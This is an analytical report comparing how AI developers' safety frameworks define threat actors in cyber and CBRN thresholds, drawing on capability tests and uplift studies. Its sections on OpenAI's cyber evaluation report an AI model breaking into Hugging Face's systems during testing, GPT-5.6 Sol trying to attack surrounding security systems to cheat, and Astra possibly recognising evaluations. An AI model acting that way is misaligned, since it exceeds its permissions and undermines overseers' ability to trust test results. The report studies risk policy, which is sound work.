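Suppose severe harm starts at $2.5 billion a year. The model crosses that threshold if the tester counts all three groups of actors, whose harm totals $3.1 billion, but stays well below it if the tester leaves out states. A tester used to Google's CBRN levels might leave them out, because those levels cover only low to medium resourced actors. Google's cyber wording excludes nobody, so read literally it includes all three groups, though Google does not confirm this.

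The harmful manipulation level has a similar gap. It describes the victims, whose beliefs and behavior change as they interact with the model, but not who is misusing it. That could be a lone fraudster or a government that runs a popular chatbot. Google's baseline is what the actor could do without generative AI, which differs greatly between the two because the government may already have broadcasters and thousands of staff to do the persuading. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

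### How OpenAI judged Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI had rated no model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, higher than High for cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence came from automated benchmarks, trials supervised by OpenAI's own experts, and tests by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI published these results among others:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
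|---|---|---|
| Analyzing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Defeating software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular: attacking real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Irregular: "Elite" challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in browser software. OpenAI thought Astra might have learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

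The supervised trials match the threshold most closely. OpenAI asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working on parts of the task). The experts could watch for danger and check the results but could not contribute ideas or steer the research. OpenAI notes that in this kind of work, a human researcher normally contributes ideas and steers the research.

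Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. It compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and the adaptation took another 12 hours.

This trial tried to exclude any help the model might get from people. It was not an uplift study, which measures what people gain from a model, so OpenAI did not need novices, a control group or an estimate of how many attackers exist. It reached a decision less than four weeks after its first suspicion, on August 7. Astra's High rating in biology, by contrast, was only precautionary.

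Leaving out the actor did not remove the need for judgment, because OpenAI had to interpret other words in the threshold:

- **"Many":** The supervised trials covered one browser and one operating system, although Irregular's successes included other browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.
- **"Hardened":** OpenAI describes both of its own targets as hardened, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI does not explain how the two findings fit together.
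- **"Without human intervention":** When announcing the decision, OpenAI paraphrased this as "without a person guiding each step", which allows for some guidance.

The last difference mattered in the browser trial, where an expert noticed that Astra had beaten an incomplete target and OpenAI then set a new goal. A user with no knowledge of security might have stopped at 29 hours with an attack that failed against the real product. The threshold does not specify whether a small intervention like setting a new goal counts.

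OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds another condition, that Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access", which somebody must provide. A person who could pay for dozens of subagents for more than a day would get closer to the tested performance than someone with an ordinary subscription. The designation is still reasonable, since Astra did compromise a current public browser and underrating such a model could do great harm. But it shows what Astra can do when OpenAI supplies the resources, not how many other people could supply them.

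### The actors return in the safeguards

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had to decide whom to guard against, and it planned for malicious users and for unauthorized actions by the model itself. For malicious use, it considered well-resourced actors and smaller operations in three scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. In each scenario, it asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack requires. The answer to this question about uplift depends on who the attacker is.

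OpenAI also varies which requests Astra will complete depending on the user. Accounts that it considers risky get a model that refuses more requests. Vetted security workers can apply for Daybreak Blue, a program with much looser limits. Astra completes 2.4 percent of ordinary users' requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92 percent of such requests from Daybreak Blue users. Defenders need these demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker with a stolen or fraudulently obtained account could misuse them. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model.

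Under OpenAI's threshold, Astra is dangerous enough to need the strongest safeguards, but the threshold names no actor and so doesn't specify how to separate legitimate users from malicious ones. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang are both possible users. OpenAI had to distinguish between them using identity checks, account behavior and restrictions on certain organizations and jurisdictions.

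### What the British network test assumed

A later test shows how an assessment's conditions can imply an attacker. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had undergone a security review and that the network contained no intentionally planted way in.

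According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best result had been against a small, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker would pay for 20 runs.

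Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would also get that result about one time in 20. The larger uncertainty is who could reproduce the conditions. The models had no cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

| Condition | What it gives the attacker | Who might have this in reality |
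|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | A model that does not refuse | Someone who has stolen the model or defeated its safeguards, or an insider at the developer |
| No active defenders | No need to avoid notice | Someone attacking an organization with little or no monitoring, or someone skilled at staying hidden |
| Extra starting access | Part of the break-in already done | An employee of the target, or someone who has obtained an employee's access |

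None of these people has to be a beginner. So even though nobody with expertise helped during the runs, the test does not show that an amateur with a public chatbot could do the same.

The lack of defenders may have affected the results on Zero Energy a great deal, since an attacker who had to stay hidden would probably have done worse. In Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra's average success rate was 52 percent for evading detection, compared with 100 percent for finding flaws and for simulated network attacks. Some of these conditions are also normal for AISI's simulated networks, known as ranges. AISI explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its ranges begin once the attacker has initial access and have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts.

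An invented example shows how much the attacker still matters. Suppose that a model always succeeds under AISI's conditions. Its uplift to an attacker who might not have those conditions is then:

uplift = (chance of getting an unguarded model) × (chance of getting initial access) × (chance of going unnoticed) × (1 − chance of finishing the attack without the model)

| Attacker | Unguarded model | Initial access | Unnoticed | Finishing without the model | Uplift |
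|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0% | 0.06 points |
| Employee of the target | 2% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Criminal group | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 3.6 points |

The criminal group gains 60 times as much as the beginner from the same model, although it already had some of the skills the model supplies. It gains more because it is better at everything the test assumed but did not measure. If the developer released the model's weights without safeguards, the first column would rise to nearly 100 percent for everyone. The beginner's uplift would then be 3 points, the group's 18 and the employee's 45, so the employee would gain the most instead.

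The test is still useful to defenders, who have no control over who attacks them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. That advice makes sense whether the attacker is an employee, a gang or an AI agent.

### Whether to leave the actor out

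Thresholds that name no actor are most practical when they describe tasks. Testers can repeat a task many times, check automatically whether the model succeeded, and run the same test on the next model, without recruiting people who match an unclear description. Thresholds that describe harm lack most of these advantages, because nobody can observe expected harm in a laboratory, and estimating it requires more information about attackers than applying a threshold about novices does.

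Thresholds that name no actor can also cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user. When one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, a threshold based on help to criminals would not have covered the danger. Before large-scale internal use of a model at its High level for cyber, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It has no such requirement for its High level in biology, which concerns help to novices. Google has a separate level for models that might be able to evade basic oversight and undermine human control.

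A model's inclinations matter as well as its abilities. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave two models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra is more dangerous on capability alone, but Sol was more willing to attack without permission. OpenAI cautions that Astra may sometimes recognize when it is being evaluated, so its restraint in tests is limited evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

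A threshold based on what a model can do alone can also come too late to cover what people can do with it. Suppose a model cannot compromise a hardened browser unaided but lets a professional do it in a week instead of a year. It would not meet the first half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the model to work without human intervention. It might count as High for removing a bottleneck, but High does not require safeguards during development on the scale that Critical does. Because people normally guide this kind of research, an expert working with a model will probably become dangerous before the model does by itself.

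A company could keep the advantages of a threshold that names no actor and still say who is likely to become dangerous. With each result, it could publish what the test supplied: the computing budget, source code, starting access, state of the safeguards and any expert help. It could then name the kinds of attackers who already have those things or could obtain them. OpenAI and AISI publish much of what their tests of Astra supplied, but neither fully describes which attackers have or could obtain it.

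## How Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others word their actors

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Microsoft and Amazon mention an attacker in their cyber thresholds, but they say little about who that attacker is. The table covers the latest frameworks of four developers: Meta's second version (April 2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and the framework that xAI (2026), now part of SpaceX, put into effect on June 30. Microsoft's framework has the same title as OpenAI's document for regulators.

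| Actor | Definition | Example | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: "low or moderate skill actors" | None | None | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models |
| Meta: "high-skilled actors" | None | None | Same |
| Microsoft: "low-skilled actor" | None | None | Current tools and information, including open-weights models |
| Microsoft: "medium-skilled actor" | None | "STEM education" | Same |
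| Microsoft: "expert" | "PhD level education in related fields" | None | Same |
| Amazon, CBRN: "non-subject matter expert" | None | None | "other publicly available research or tools" |
| Amazon, cyber: "moderately skilled actor" | None | "undergraduate level understanding of offensive cyber activities or operations" | Same |
| xAI, cyber: "less sophisticated actors" and "well-resourced ones" | None | For the well-resourced, advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, long-running hacking teams) | None |

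Microsoft's expert is the only actor with a definition. A tester could check whether someone has the required PhD, and the words "related fields" exclude an astronomer, whom Google's 2024 definition included. Amazon's cyber attacker and Microsoft's medium-skilled actor have examples instead. The example "STEM education" gives no level, so it fits both a sixteen-year-old taking chemistry at school and a retired engineering professor. The other actors have only labels. xAI uses its labels only to describe the risk, not in a threshold.

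### Meta's pairing of skill with impact

OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds on both the actor's skill or resources and whether the agent is known or novel. Meta also grades how much damage the weapon could do.

| Meta's outcome | Skill | Weapon | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Low and moderate | Known, medium-impact | Small cells |
| CB 2 | High | High-impact, "with capabilities equivalent to known agents" | A well-resourced group |
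| CB 3 | High | High-impact biological, with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources |

CB 2 covers experts who want a known agent, a combination that OpenAI and Anthropic leave out. It also makes many modified agents easier to classify. Upgrading a weaker agent until it matches an existing high-impact one falls under CB 2, while CB 3 applies only if the agent gains significant new capabilities.

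Like OpenAI, Meta considers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools cannot already produce. This is probably why it has no outcome for highly skilled people who want a medium-impact weapon, since they can presumably make one already.

By the same rule, Meta seems to assume that a well-resourced group of experts cannot yet produce a high-impact known agent, or cannot do so at the same scale or cost. This assumption is doubtful for governments with offensive weapons programs. Meta says it considered both state and non-state actors, but CB 2 makes more sense if the group is private.

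The degrees mentioned in Meta's framework describe the model rather than the actors. For CB 1, Meta's examples of what a model would need include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarize science for "a non-expert audience". That last phrase is the best clue to whom Meta means by less skilled actors.

Meta does not say where moderate skill ends and high skill begins, and that boundary can determine whether a model's help counts toward a threshold. For example, a woman with a master's degree in microbiology might join a small cell to make a medium-impact agent. A model's help to her counts toward CB 1 if Meta's testers consider her moderately skilled, but toward neither CB 1 nor CB 2 if they consider her highly skilled, because CB 2 requires a high-impact weapon.

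### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. In April 2026, it made "substantially contribute" the main test instead and defined both phrases. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor in a given outcome", and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor".

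Suppose a model guides a small cell through making a toxic chemical. The model is a material factor but not an essential one if a retired chemist would have given the cell the same guidance. It is both material and essential if the cell knew no chemist and would have given up without the model.

The old test therefore depended heavily on what else the actor could do. A group with plenty of money can usually hire someone or try another method, so a model would rarely be essential to it, however much time the model saved. The new test makes the scenarios about well-resourced groups much easier to meet, and is about as loose as Anthropic's former phrase "significantly help".

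In the same revision, Meta softened the consequences of High and Critical ratings. High changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Critical changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The older test remains in one part of the Critical level, which covers a model that would uniquely enable a scenario and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release.

Meta also has two baselines. It excludes general-purpose AI when deciding whether an outcome is net new, but describes the control group in an uplift study as having existing AI models. So if today's chatbots already gave a small cell most of the help it needed, an uplift study of Meta's latest model could find almost no effect, yet Meta could still treat the outcome as net new.

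### Microsoft and the clauses OpenAI dropped

Microsoft specifies an actor for every CBRN level above Low. Its actor-threat pairs closely match those in OpenAI's 2023 framework, including three that OpenAI has since dropped.

| Microsoft's level | Actor | Threat | Same pair at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Expert | Known | Dropped in April 2025 |
| High | Expert | Novel | Dropped in April 2025 |
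| High | Medium-skilled actor | Known | Kept, with a novice |
| Critical | Expert | Highly dangerous novel | Kept |
| Critical | Low-skilled actor | Known | Dropped in April 2025 |

Microsoft probably drew on OpenAI's older framework and kept the pairs when OpenAI dropped them. Microsoft (2025) published its first edition in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's revision, and that edition graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft's change log for 2026 lists no revision of the CBRN levels, only unspecified "edits and additions for clarity".

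Microsoft can release a model at the Medium level, but it says it will publish each model's risk classification. This means its framework still provides an early signal about experts and known weapons, which OpenAI's no longer does.

Microsoft's low-skilled actor resembles OpenAI's old "anyone" and presumably means people without a STEM education. Microsoft's High and Critical thresholds differ in the degree of help as well as the actor. To be rated High, a model must give a medium-skilled actor "a meaningful uplift", whereas to be rated Critical it need only "significantly" lower the barriers for a low-skilled one. A model that explained technical papers in plain language might lower a barrier for thousands of untrained people without bringing any of them close to a weapon. If Microsoft applied its wording literally, it could have to rate that model Critical.

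Microsoft requires safety measures before release at both the High and Critical levels, so the main difference is security. Models at High need protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Models at Critical need the strongest protection Microsoft has, and the company says some of the necessary practices still have to mature.

In cybersecurity, Microsoft names an actor at the same three levels:

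- **Medium:** a low-skilled actor who gets help with simple phishing or impersonation
- **High:** a "low-to-medium skilled" actor who gets help with highly disruptive attacks, for example through newly discovered flaws
- **Critical:** a low-skilled actor who gets help finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or a "well-resourced and expert actor" whom the model enables to use new strategies against hardened targets

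The High and Critical levels overlap. If a model helps a low-skilled person find an unknown flaw and use it against a power company, both descriptions fit. Naming the actor does not separate the levels here, because both describe a low-skilled actor doing nearly the same task.

Microsoft's choice of actor also affects how hard its testers should push a model. They are supposed to extrapolate from their own effort to the resources that actors in the relevant threat model would have. For the first clause of the Critical cyber level, they would have to imagine a beginner with one chatbot account, and for the second, an expert team with money for custom tools.

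### What Amazon's non-expert lacks

Amazon's CBRN threshold describes the actor as a "non-subject matter expert", which excludes experts but does not describe the people it includes. The phrase also does not specify the subject, though the threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A nuclear engineer, for example, may know nothing about growing bacteria. Amazon would presumably count her as a non-expert if she wanted a biological weapon, but the wording does not make this clear.

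The model must also provide "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable the non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so one lucky success would not meet the threshold.

Amazon gives more detail about its cyber attacker. Its example is a person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, rather than a particular qualification, so it includes people who taught themselves. A computer science degree may not cover offensive work. However, recent models have made this actor less important. The threshold is about discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. If a model can do that almost unaided, as GPT-6 Astra did with a browser, it matters little how much the person who gives it the goal understands.

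In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Amazon researchers and outside specialists define the CBRN non-expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science. They set a minimum and a maximum level of education for most of the weapon types. For biological weapons, a participant must have passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as cell biology or genetics, but must not have completed a major or minor in biology or a related field.

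This is much narrower than the phrase in the framework. A physics graduate who never took college biology falls below the minimum, and a biology graduate exceeds the maximum. A history graduate with one biology course fits best, and is close to the example OpenAI used in 2023 and later removed.

### xAI's answer rate

xAI's score-based thresholds come from its December 2025 framework. xAI (2025) would release a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test developed with SecureBio. xAI also listed four public benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skills, including one on practical virology, but had not yet set pass marks for them.

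An answer rate measures whether a system refuses with its safeguards in place, not what the underlying model could do. A very dangerous model would pass if it nearly always refused, while a weak one that answered everything would fail. The rate therefore does not show when a model has become more dangerous.

A 5 percent answer rate on restricted questions offers much less protection against a patient attacker than against a casual one. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who asked once would probably fail, but someone who asked 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). This calculation is simplified, since real attempts are not independent and xAI could block a persistent user.

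The choice of questions can also imply a kind of attacker. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the dangerous tasks in a test by LatchBio, an outside evaluator. The remaining 41 percent or so can't be compared with the one-in-20 figure, because LatchBio disguised its 46 dangerous tasks as ordinary research and hid the hazard in data or mislabeled files. Doing that would take a good knowledge of biology, whereas a beginner would be more likely to ask directly. The LatchBio result therefore suggests more about skilled attackers than about novices, although the benchmark names neither.

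In June 2026, xAI removed the one-in-20 limit and the list of benchmarks. It now says it reviews "risk tiers" for each category of risk before accepting the remaining risk, and it refers to thresholds that a model may reach. It publishes neither the tiers nor the thresholds, so outsiders can no longer tell whether they involve an actor.

xAI does describe cyber attackers in more detail in the new text. In December, outside assessments had placed its models below a human professional at offensive work. By June, xAI thought frontier models could already provide meaningful uplift, lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers and potentially speeding up well-resourced ones. xAI does not say how much enabling or accelerating would be too much.

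### Agreement on the label

The strongest evidence that developers are converging comes from their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on a threshold for uplift to non-experts. Amazon also takes its explanation of uplift studies from the Forum, and Microsoft cites the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which treats mapping how a model could lead to severe harm as central to threat modeling.

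Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all worry about a model that lets people without advanced expertise make weapons that experts could already make, but they agree less on who those people are. A biology graduate is Anthropic's typical lower-tier actor and Microsoft's medium-skilled one. Amazon's researchers consider her too expert to take part in their study, and Meta might call her moderately or highly skilled.

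Comparisons can make the wordings look more alike than they are. The Amazon study compares five developers' frameworks and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It puts OpenAI's "novice actors" and Google's "low to medium resourced" actors in the same row, under people who are not subject matter experts. But Google's phrase is about resources rather than expertise, so it can include a virologist with little money.

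METR (2025) examined whether nine newer policies, including those of Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA, had the same components as the first three, such as capability thresholds. Two companies can both set capability thresholds but have entirely different attackers in mind. Shanghai AI Lab, which worked on its framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, has a category for lone actors with postdoctoral expertise. None of the four developers in the table at the start of this section defines such an actor.

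*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an independent study, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not show that a company defines its actors vaguely. But the study found many aspects missing or under-specified, and an undefined "low-skilled actor" fits that description.

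Some developers' frameworks have become less precise over time. OpenAI and Anthropic have removed details about their lower-tier actors, and xAI has removed its answer rate. The main exception is Anthropic's footnotes about a well-resourced team. If this continues, the frameworks may sound more alike simply because they contain fewer details that could differ.

The frameworks agree least on actors in cybersecurity. Microsoft's attackers range from low-skilled to expert, and Amazon's is moderately skilled. Meta, like OpenAI and Google, names no attacker in its main cyber scenarios and instead describes the target's security, the cost of the attack or the time human experts would need. Shared guidance on cybersecurity also came later, with the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) appearing in February 2026, nine months after the biosafety brief.

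### One model, two verdicts

Two developers could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold only because they define the actor differently. Suppose both use a known biological agent, the same baseline and a threshold of 10 percentage points of uplift. The chances of success below are invented.

| Person | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
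|---|---|---|---|
| History graduate with one course in cell biology | 0% | 3% | 3 points |
| Biology graduate | 4% | 18% | 14 points |

Two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. One that adopted the definition in Amazon's study would test people like the history graduate and place the model below the threshold, while one that used Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled actor could test biology graduates and conclude that the model had crossed it.

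In practice, it would be hard to attribute different results to the choice of actor alone, because the real thresholds differ in other ways too. Microsoft may compare a model with open-weights models that are already available. If one of those had raised the biology graduate's chance to 15 percent, the new model's uplift would be only 3 points, and Microsoft might then place the model below its threshold.

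Amazon's word "reliably" could have the same effect. The Amazon study found no equivalent for CBRN weapons in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Its own standard for biological weapons was partly based on 89 known plots, in 23 of which the attackers used an agent. On that basis, it required an average chance of at least 26 percent that a plan would lead to the delivery of a weapon. The biology graduate's 18 percent would probably be too low, even if Amazon had accepted her as a non-expert.

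No published case seems to show how the choice of actor alone changes a model's rating, but a model rated under both Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks could. Microsoft applies its framework to another company's model if it retrains that model with more than a third of the computing power used to build it. Suppose Microsoft retrained an OpenAI model this much without changing its biology capabilities, and the model enabled both novices and people with no scientific training to make a known agent. OpenAI would rate the model High because its framework no longer distinguishes between these two groups, while Microsoft would rate it Critical because it enabled low-skilled actors to make the agent.

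Both companies would have to add safeguards before releasing the model, so the public might see little difference. The disagreement would matter more inside the companies, since Microsoft would have to apply its strongest security to a model that OpenAI could protect at a lower level.

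## How uplift studies turn actor wording into participants

Before a developer can measure how much its model helps novices, somebody has to recruit some. For an uplift study, researchers must turn a phrase like Anthropic's "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" into rules about who can take part. They have to decide:

1. the least and the most training a participant may have
2. how to find skills that a degree does not reveal
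3. how much time, equipment and software each participant gets
4. what the comparison group may use
5. what result would mean that the model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic's phrase helps only with the first decision, and only by giving one example of a degree. Anthropic's general requirements for its own tests are that they involve real people in conditions close to the threat and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. The main published studies all compare a model with the internet, but their participants and conditions differ greatly.

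RAND and OpenAI published early trials within a week of each other in January 2024. RAND asked teams to plan attacks (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*), and OpenAI gave research tasks to biologists and students. Three more studies followed in 2026. Active Site, a research organization, tested novices in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Scale AI, which provides data and testing to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Amazon researchers and Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, wrote *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Anthropic has run smaller trials for several of its models.

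| Study | Participants | Task and time | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack over seven weeks | Internet | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Five research tasks in up to five hours | Internet | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
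| Anthropic, Claude 4, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Planning how to acquire a weapon in up to two days | Basic internet resources | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet | 5.2% finished the main tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks of up to 13 hours | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
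| Amazon and Nemesys, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Planning an attack in one or two days | Ordinary search engine | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, 2026 | 10 chemists with PhDs | A scenario about a novel chemical agent | Internet | Moderate uplift |

### The two trials of January 2024

In RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious nonstate actors. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Most teams combined several kinds of skill, though a few had operational experience and little knowledge of biology. Each member could work for up to 80 hours.

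The plans made with a model were not significantly more viable. If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large as the one RAND found about 64 percent of the time. RAND concluded that the language models of the day did not measurably change the risk of an attack. However, with 15 teams, the trial could detect only a very large effect, and RAND acknowledged that a team's result depended heavily on who was in it. The trial is also weak evidence about novices, because most teams included people who were not novices.

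The students in OpenAI's trial matched the company's threshold more closely. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had given an introductory biology course as its example of basic training. It then recruited 50 people for the trial who had taken at least one university biology course. This requirement had no upper limit, and the group was older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

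The trial also included 50 experts, who gained 0.88 points in accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the students. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, which refused some of them. About 10 percent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could have come from their knowledge, their less restricted model, or both, so the trial doesn't show which group a model helps more.

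Even so, on two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it. OpenAI also noted that the overall gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only accuracy. Because it measured several outcomes, it applied a stricter standard to each.

### Minimums and maximums

Active Site did the opposite of OpenAI and set a maximum but no minimum. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the kinds of laboratory work in the trial. They had to be adults who could follow written instructions in English, but they needed no particular education. Of these studies, this one comes closest to defining its actor by hands-on experience instead of schooling.

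Undergraduates made up 81 percent of the participants. Half came from biological sciences, 32 percent from other STEM fields, and 18 percent from the humanities or elsewhere. Most had not finished a degree, so they fell slightly short of Anthropic's example of a STEM degree. For a biological weapon, about half had the "relevant" background that OpenAI's current definition requires.

The Amazon study set both a minimum and a maximum level of education for three of the four weapon types. The chemical and radiological rules resemble the biological rule, which requires at least one college course. For nuclear weapons, the researchers set no minimum and allowed up to two courses in nuclear science. They thought the main nuclear danger was stealing and smuggling material, which ordinary degrees don't teach. To find people who fit, the researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000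 registered and 527 produced usable results.

The Amazon researchers excluded everyone else because, they argue, people with no training could not act on a model's guidance and so would add little risk. This assumption is plausible for laboratory work, but the researchers could have tested it by including some untrained people in their study.

They give two reasons for excluding more skilled people. The first, that Amazon's threshold concerns people whom a model newly enables, is sound. The second, that including experts would inflate the measured effect because they can already plan an attack, is mistaken if the comparison group contains equally skilled experts. The experts' existing ability would then raise both groups' scores, and if it changed the measured uplift at all, it would more likely shrink it by leaving less room for improvement.

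Scale AI and SecureBio recruited two kinds of novice. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and the other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. The ten did the written and multiple-choice tests, which made up six of the eight sets of tasks. The 47, who best match Anthropic's wording, did the programming tasks in the other two sets, usually one task each. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current wordings would probably exclude the ten, though they would fit the "anyone" in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

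Anthropic published the least about its participants. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states the threshold about undergraduate STEM degrees a few pages before it describes the planning trial. It calls the trial's participants novices and says that SepalAI and Mercor supplied them. It doesn't give their education or laboratory experience, so readers cannot tell whether they were physics graduates, biology graduates or neither.

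Anthropic is more specific elsewhere in the same card. To set a standard for a test of weapons knowledge, it had people at three levels answer the questions: novices with STEM degrees, "intermediates" with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with PhDs in it. A biology graduate was therefore an intermediate in this test, although she also fits the threshold's wording. This suggests Anthropic has someone like the physics graduate in mind, who is harder for a model to enable than a biology graduate.

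| Actor wording | Closest participants | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023: basic training, such as one biology course | OpenAI's 50 students | Older and better educated than intended |
| OpenAI 2025: "basic relevant technical background" | Active Site's 153 novices | Only half in biological fields |
| Anthropic: "undergraduate STEM degrees" | Scale AI and SecureBio's 47 programmers | Chosen partly for a skill the wording does not mention |
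| Anthropic: "undergraduate STEM degrees" | Contractors in the Claude 4 trial | Education not published |
| Amazon: "non-subject matter expert" | The 527 people in the Amazon study | Untrained people excluded, though the wording covers them |
| Anthropic: "a well-resourced team" | Chemists and biologists with PhDs | Days of work, and no budget of millions |

### Finding skills that a degree does not show

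Recruitment rules usually depend on what applicants say about themselves. Scale AI and SecureBio relied on self-reported backgrounds. Active Site surveyed participants about their biology experience, and 84 percent scored 10 or less out of 30. Someone who wanted the paid work could understate what they knew. A person might also honestly report no training but have useful skills from a hobby or a kitchen job.

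The Amazon researchers set the maximum background at a partly completed major or equivalent professional or recreational experience, so a self-taught hobbyist with more experience than that would not qualify. They asked about coursework in a survey and checked each registrant by hand.

Active Site also checked participants' practical skills, though not as part of recruitment. Everyone began with a basic exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. So few met the standard at first that the researchers relaxed it on the second day to let participants move on. This is better evidence than a survey would be that the participants were laboratory beginners.

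Participants also differ in their skill with AI, which none of the companies' definitions of a less skilled actor mentions. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day, while very few of its experts did. Some of Scale AI and SecureBio's recruits had experience in testing models or writing prompts. The Amazon researchers tried to spread such experience evenly across their groups. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to a group. The training makes the two groups easier to compare, but also makes the participants slightly less typical of people with a basic technical background, many of whom have never had such training.

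### Planning on paper and working in a laboratory

Most uplift studies end with a written answer. In Anthropic's Claude 4 trial, participants drafted a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent, but every plan contained critical failures.

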